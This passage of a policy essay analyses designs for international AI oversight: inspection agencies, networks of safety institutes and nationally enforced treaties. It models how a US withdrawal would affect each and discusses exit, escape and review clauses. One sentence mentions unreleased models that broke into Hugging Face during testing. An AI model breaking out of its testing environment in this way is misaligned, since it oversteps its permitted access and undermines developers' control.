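Burnham's language suits a populist age because it offers voters control instead of asking them to give some up. The central promise is that humans must keep control of AI, and Burnham said that its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The word "compact" in the name is a weaker choice, because the campaign against the UN migration compact may have led some European voters to distrust it.

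The plan depends on the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Both belong to the G20, and either could weaken the text or prevent agreement.

Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids binding British companies to rules that their competitors don't face. But a treaty of this kind can be no stronger than the national laws that enforce it, and Britain would be asking others to enforce standards that its own institute cannot yet make companies follow. Passing a law first would give other governments a model and show that Britain was willing to accept some of the burden.

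### Whether weak regulators would let dangerous models through

Countries that enforce a treaty themselves have an incentive to be lenient. A country that approves an AI model quickly gets the jobs and tax revenue, while other countries share the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers prefer international agreements to national rules, partly because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

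The danger grows with the number of countries that can produce such a model. If each of n regulators has a chance q of letting a dangerous model through in a year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each national regulator independently has a 5% chance of failing to enforce a treaty, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with two countries and 40% with ten. The 5% is illustrative, and independence is a generous assumption because one lenient regulator puts pressure on the others to relax too.

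Differences between national laws would make leniency hard to spot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction it studied regulates the same four functions in similar terms, but that their laws differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which general-purpose models the rules cover. A certifier would have to judge whether a law that relies on a written description covers the same models as one that sets a computation threshold.

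Supporters reply that peer review and limits on market access can push weak regulators to improve, and aviation provides good evidence. In 2015 the UN aviation agency publicly flagged serious safety failings in Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, without foreign officials giving the airlines any orders, and the UN agency removed the flag in 2017.

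Money laundering rules have similar force. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that investment from abroad falls by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF puts a country on its "grey list" of those with weak controls. But Turkey responded to FATF's criticism with a 2020 law that also gave its interior minister new powers over charities and campaign groups. An AI treaty that told governments to control dangerous models could likewise give a populist leader an excuse to restrict models' political output.

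It is less clear that trade penalties would make an AI treaty effective. Trager and colleagues support linking treaties to trade by citing *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). But the treaties that paper found effective were themselves about trade and finance. A safety treaty with a trade penalty attached may not work as well.

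Aviation also shows how a respected regulator can fail. The American authorities let Boeing's own staff carry out much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the plane first, and most other countries had followed by the time the United States grounded it, three days after the second crash. Other countries' right to ground the plane protected passengers, who would have been falsely reassured by a certificate for the American regulator.

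AI regulators would be harder to certify than aviation regulators, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations". A certifier could check whether a regulator had enough money, legal powers and independence from industry, but not whether the models it approved were safe. Every member should therefore keep the right to retest a model before allowing it on its market.

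Market pressure is also weakest on the United States and China, where AI oversight needs it most because the leading developers are based there. A small country would tighten its rules to avoid losing access to chips and customers, but a boycott of products made with American AI would hurt the countries that imposed it. For now, national discretion is a problem mainly because it lets these two powerful governments be lenient with their own companies.

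Even a credible boycott would affect only models that a company wants to sell abroad. A developer can use its most capable model internally for months to write code or do research, as the leading companies already do with unreleased models. No importing country could have refused the models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still being tested. Only a government with authority over the laboratory could have required better precautions, so a treaty that relies on national enforcement needs rules for training and internal use as well as sale.

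## How the three designs fare when a major member turns against them

All three designs work best while their members support them. Testing each against the same crisis gives a better idea of what would be left if the United States, the most important member, stopped supporting them.

### One crisis under three designs

Suppose the United States has joined, and officials visit an American data centre to check for an undeclared training run. Somebody leaks their report, which names the site and gives the number of chips inside. A rumour spreads that foreigners can switch off the nation's AI. At the next election, a party that has promised to leave wins the presidency.

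With an inspection agency, the officials would be international staff. With a network or a treaty enforced nationally, they would be Americans who shared their findings with other members.

The rumour is closest to true for an agency that can halt a training run, as in MIRI's draft treaty, although halting a run does not switch off models already in use. The rumour is false for a network or a nationally enforced treaty. But under all three designs, foreigners received information about an American site, so the party has a real grievance to build on.

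| | Inspection agency | Network of institutes | Treaty enforced nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The president can refuse visas and entry, and give notice of withdrawal; the agency can only report this | A minister can end participation with a letter, or cut the institute's budget | The president can give notice; only Congress can repeal the law that applies the treaty |
| What stops at once | Visits to American sites | News of tests on unreleased American models | Nothing on paper, but the regulator may stop enforcing |
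| What continues | Inspections elsewhere, satellite images, chip makers' sales records | Published methods, and tests of models anyone can use | The American law, and other members' rules for their own markets |
| How a later government returns | It rejoins and accounts for what happened in the gap | Its officials start attending again | It resumes enforcement, and rejoins if the exit has taken effect |

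The agency would lose the most on the first day, even if its treaty required members to give notice before leaving. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It announced that it was suspending the treaty six months later. According to Wasil and colleagues, both countries promised to keep to the limits on warheads, but without inspections it was harder to confirm that they did. Other countries could rely less on a similar promise about AI, because satellites can count missile silos but not training runs.

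Of the three designs, a network would be the easiest to rejoin, at least formally. But Kahler points out that strongman leaders push aside the same officials whose foreign contacts sustain international cooperation. A new government could send someone to the next meeting within weeks and still need years to rebuild the institute. An agency's returning inspectors might never learn of a model trained while they were away, because it could be on a disk anywhere.

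Other governments may also be less willing to trust a country that has left before. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it.

The new president might also stay in the agreement and obstruct it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. An AI agreement would need updates far more often as algorithms improved. If one hostile member could freeze the threshold, the agreement would soon cover the wrong models, so members should be able to revise the threshold by majority vote.

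### A model of depth and coverage

A deep agency that loses its largest member may achieve less than a shallow network that keeps it. A small model can show when this happens. It is only illustrative, because the computing shares are estimates but every other number is an assumption. Expected oversight is

E = D × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃)

where D is depth, the fraction of the risk that the rules remove where they apply. Each s is a share of the world's frontier computing, for the United States, China and everyone else, and each p is the chance that they are taking part. The sum in brackets is expected coverage.

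Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* recently estimated that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for other countries. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production.

Suppose that, where each applied, an agency would remove 60% of the risk and a network would remove 20%. The network's figure for China is zero because China is not a member.

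| | Depth | US takes part | China takes part | Others take part | Expected coverage | Expected oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.6 | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Network | 0.2 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, the agency removes 30% of the total risk on average and the network 16%, even though the United States is more likely than not to be outside the agency. To find where the order reverses, replace the 40% with an unknown p and set the two results equal:

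0.6 × (0.72p + 0.212) = 0.162

This gives p ≈ 0.08. The agency stays ahead unless the American chance of taking part falls below about 8%.

That threshold looks low, but it depends heavily on some of the assumptions.

| Assumptions | US chance below which the network leads |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| Shares of 75% for the US, 15% for China and 10% for others | 12% |
| Shares of 69%, 15% and 16% | 5% |
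| Agency four times as deep as the network, not three | None; the agency always leads |
| Agency only twice as deep | 27% |
| If the US is out, China is out too and others take part with a 50% chance | 21% |
| Oversight without the US is worth nothing | 28% |
| Oversight without the US is worth nothing, and the agency is only twice as deep | 43% |

The choice among published estimates of computing shares hardly matters. The 75% and 15% come from Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and the remaining countries 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States.

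China's share is the hardest to estimate. Smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's future share depends partly on American policy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Nvidia was preparing to export its more advanced H200 chips to China. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

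The effect of a member's exit also depends on whether oversight is based on a data centre's location or its owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including chips in other countries. An American exit could therefore affect data centres in Europe or Asia, although the governments there could still send inspectors.

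Depth matters much more, and nobody knows how to measure it. The assumption that oversight is still useful without the United States is also doubtful. In the model, an agency without American participation removes 13% of the risk, because it still covers part of the remaining 28% of computing. But if the danger comes mainly from the most capable AI models, and American companies build most of those, the true figure could be close to zero.

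The chance that the United States takes part in an agency also depends on whether it joins. If it has a 10% chance of joining and an 80% chance of then staying, its chance of taking part is 8%, right at the threshold. After Trump's speech at the UN, 10% might be too high an estimate for the next few years. The network doesn't face this problem because the United States is already a member.

The model can also be used to estimate how much a concession must increase participation to make up for lost depth. Suppose that a national security exemption cuts the agency's depth from 0.6 to 0.4. To keep expected oversight at 0.30, coverage must rise from 0.50 to 0.75, so the exemption has to raise the chance of American participation from 40% to about 75%. A nationally enforced treaty with a depth of 0.4 would need the same 75% chance to match the original agency. Negotiators who give up depth to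 win over a reluctant government should ask whether theLIKELY increase in participation is close to that large.

### Why easy exit attracts members and weakens commitment

Most treaties that let members leave make leaving quite simple. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that the usual exit clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. In a sample of 142 treaties, 60% had such a clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

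An exit clause makes it less risky to join an agreement whose results are uncertain, so more governments join, and they may accept stricter rules than they otherwise would. But it also lets a member leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. This weakens the agreement even before anyone leaves, because governments that expect others to quit have less reason to spend money on complying. In the model, easy exit makes governments more likely to join but less likely to stay, and it reduces the depth of the agreement.

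These effects can cancel out. If easier exit raises the chance of joining from 30% to 50% but lowers the chance of staying from 80% to 50%, the chance that a state both joins and stays rises only from 24% to 25%. Even a small loss of depth could then leave the agreement worse off.

The trade-off may be less severe than it sounds, because governments also worry about other members leaving. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 environmental treaties, mainly between 2004 and 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods. States were also more likely to sign if they had already accepted many treaties with the same type of exit clause, perhaps because the same legal advisers handle successive treaties and prefer familiar wording.

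Few of the treaties had long notice periods, and signing a treaty is a weaker commitment than ratifying it. Still, the finding suggests that AI negotiators need not offer the easiest possible exit to attract members. China might well prefer an agreement that the United States could not leave in a few months.

### Notice periods and waiting periods

A notice period delays an exit after a government announces it, and a waiting period stops a new member from giving notice for a fixed time. AI oversight has two problems that Koremenos and Nau, whose study Helfer summarises, found in treaties with longer periods. Notice periods were longer where members are tempted to break the rules while others keep them, and waiting periods were longer where governments may struggle to keep their own promises over time.

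Under the Paris climate agreement, members must wait three years before they can give a year's notice to leave, so Trump's first exit took more than three years and did not take effect until the day after the 2020 presidential election. By the time he ordered his second exit, the three-year wait had run out and leaving took only a year. A waiting period protects an agreement while it is new, but not from a president elected several years later.

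A two-year notice period would almost always include a congressional election, which would give voters a chance to object. But it would not guarantee continued cooperation, because a government can turn inspectors away while still legally bound by the agreement. Notice periods work better when a member would lose something valuable by ending cooperation early, such as access to other members' chips.

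Two less common clauses could help. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a government leaves. An AI treaty could similarly require a former member to keep other countries' secrets and to continue reporting incidents involving models it trained as a member. Under the Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal during a war does not take effect until peace returns. An AI treaty could also delay any exit until inspectors finished any open investigation, so that a government could not leave just to avoid a finding.

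### A way to suspend the rules without leaving

An escape clause lets a government temporarily stop applying a rule while remaining a member. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a mathematical model of two trading countries to work out when such a clause helps. In the model, neither country's leaders can predict how strongly domestic companies will demand protection from imports. Sometimes the pressure is so great that a government breaks the agreement even though it would prefer to keep it.

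In a simplified version of Rosendorff and Milner's model, x is what a government gains politically by breaking a rule now, V is the value it places on future cooperation, and k is the penalty for using the escape clause. Without the clause, the agreement collapses whenever x > V. With it, as long as k is smaller than V, the government suspends the rule whenever x > k, accepts the penalty and later returns to compliance. Governments suspend the rules constantly if k is close to zero, and might as well leave if k is larger than V. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate penalty makes agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting.

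Real escape clauses have not always worked this way. Governments used the main escape clause in the old world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer notes that the compensation they were supposed to pay gradually stopped mattering. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, and the governments that do so most are stable democracies where courts and voters can hold leaders to account. Autocratic governments step up abuses during emergencies, including abuses of rights that no government may suspend under the treaties.

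In the data-centre crisis, an escape clause would give the new president an alternative to leaving. The president could suspend visits for 90 days, tell supporters that foreigners no longer had access, and let the visits resume once the leak was out of the news. That might satisfy voters who cared more about the insult than about the treaty.

But suspending an AI rule is more dangerous than suspending a trade rule. A government can lower a tariff again and compensate the exporters it harmed, whereas a developer could finish a large training run within 90 days and keep the model. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons contained no escape clause, and a similar danger may be one reason. An AI treaty could let members suspend visits but not the limits themselves, and require that tamper-proof counters in data centres keep running. The penalty for suspending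 should apply automatically, for example by stopping chip deliveries from other members, because a penalty that needs a vote or a ruling is easy to block.

### Review dates and independent money

Agreements with an end date can be more reliable than permanent ones when the future is hard to predict. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept the quotas because the agreement was short. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% while cooperation continued.

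The argument applies well to AI, where nobody knows which countries will lead in ten years or what a given amount of computation will produce. China might refuse permanent limits that preserved an American lead but accept the same limits for five years.

The consequence of a failed review matters more than the review's date. A hostile president can end an agreement by doing nothing if it lapses unless every member renews it. If the agreement instead continues unless members agree to change it, the president has to leave openly and accept the consequences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used neither rule. A majority of members could extend it after an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

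Independent funding would stop a government from quietly weakening an agency by withholding its dues. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from fees, mainly for international patent applications, so withheld dues do little damage. An AI agency could charge for certifying models or take a small levy on advanced chips. However, most of the money would come from a few companies, most of them American, so the agency could also lose this income if the United States left. A reserve of about two years' spending would give the agency time to shrink or find other income.

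A possible drawback is that a president who could not make a show of cutting the agency's budget might withdraw instead. Helfer lists withholding money among the informal ways governments loosen their commitments without leaving.

### Who approves joining and who approves leaving

An American president can accept some international agreements alone or with ordinary legislation (executive agreements), while a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long the two kinds last, using 7,966 agreements on official lists from 1982 to 2012. A typical agreement had an estimated 15% chance of ending within that period if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement. Nyarko suggests that a president who makes the effort to win Senate approval shows a more serious intention to comply.

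Koremenos objects that Nyarko counted agreements as failures even when governments had always meant them to end. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four short agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the terms each time. Each one expired, but cooperation continued. The objection is a good one, and the gap Nyarko found probably overstates how much a Senate vote helps an agreement last.

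A Senate vote also does not stop a later president from leaving. In 2023 Congress prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the approval of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) calls this the first law of its kind. The Justice Department had claimed in 2020 that the president alone controls withdrawal. That year Trump ignored a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights. Courts have not settled the dispute, partly because it is hard to find anyone with the right to sue. A similar law for AI would make leaving more awkward but might not prevent it.

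Legislatures elsewhere have more control over withdrawal. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its withdrawal. That year Britain's Supreme Court also required a vote in Parliament before the government could begin leaving the EU. Parliament gave its approval within weeks, because few members wanted to defy the referendum. A legislative vote can stop a government that acts alone, but it offers less protection against a party that has just won an election by promising to leave.

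The Senate's approval may matter more for rejoining a treaty than for leaving one. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that the Senate's original consent usually survives a withdrawal, so a later president could rejoin without a second vote. This would work best for treaties open to many countries, since rejoining a treaty between two countries requires the other side to agree again. *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (Rademaker, 2021) judged some proposals for avoiding a new vote legally unsupportable and others impractical. President Joe Biden then decided not to rejoin Open Skies, so the idea remains untested. Senators could remove the doubt by writing permission to rejoin into their original resolution.

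Getting 67 senators to approve an AI treaty would be very difficult, and seeking their approval could lower the chance that the United States joins by more than it raises the chance that it stays. An ordinary law that requires American developers to test their models may be a better use of political effort, because it needs fewer votes and a president who leaves the treaty cannot repeal the law.

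### Combining a network with a narrow treaty

Governments could combine the designs. The existing network of institutes could develop the tests and revise them within weeks, which no treaty conference could do. A narrow treaty could require each member to run the tests on its most capable models, including those that companies use only internally, and to report serious incidents. National regulators would enforce the treaty.

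If the treaty adds 0.2 of depth to the network's 0.2, and countries are as likely to join it as to join the agency, expected oversight is about 0.26, less than the agency's 0.30. The treaty and network together would match the agency only if the treaty were narrow enough to raise the chance of the United States taking part from 40% to about 66%.

The combination does better after the crisis. If the United States left the treaty but remained as likely as before to take part in the network, expected oversight would be about 0.20, compared with 0.13 for an agency without the United States. If it left both, the figure would be about 0.07. The benefit therefore depends on giving the treaty and the network separate names, budgets and membership, so that a president who leaves the treaty does not automatically leave the network.

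The United States has made this kind of partial exit before. In October 2018 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving a protocol that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treatment of diplomats, but it stayed in the main convention on diplomatic relations. An AI treaty could similarly put inspections in a separate protocol, so that a government elected on a promise to leave could keep its promise by leaving only that part. But this would also make inspections the easiest part to abandon, which would help a government that had something to hide.

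If the treaty takes effect only after both the United States and China have ratified it, either country could block it by staying out. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, and it has still not taken effect. Negotiators may want such a rule anyway, because it would reassure each country that it would not be bound while its rival stayed free. It would be safer to apply the duties to test models and report incidents to countries as they join, and to delay only the limits on computation until both the United States and China have ratified.
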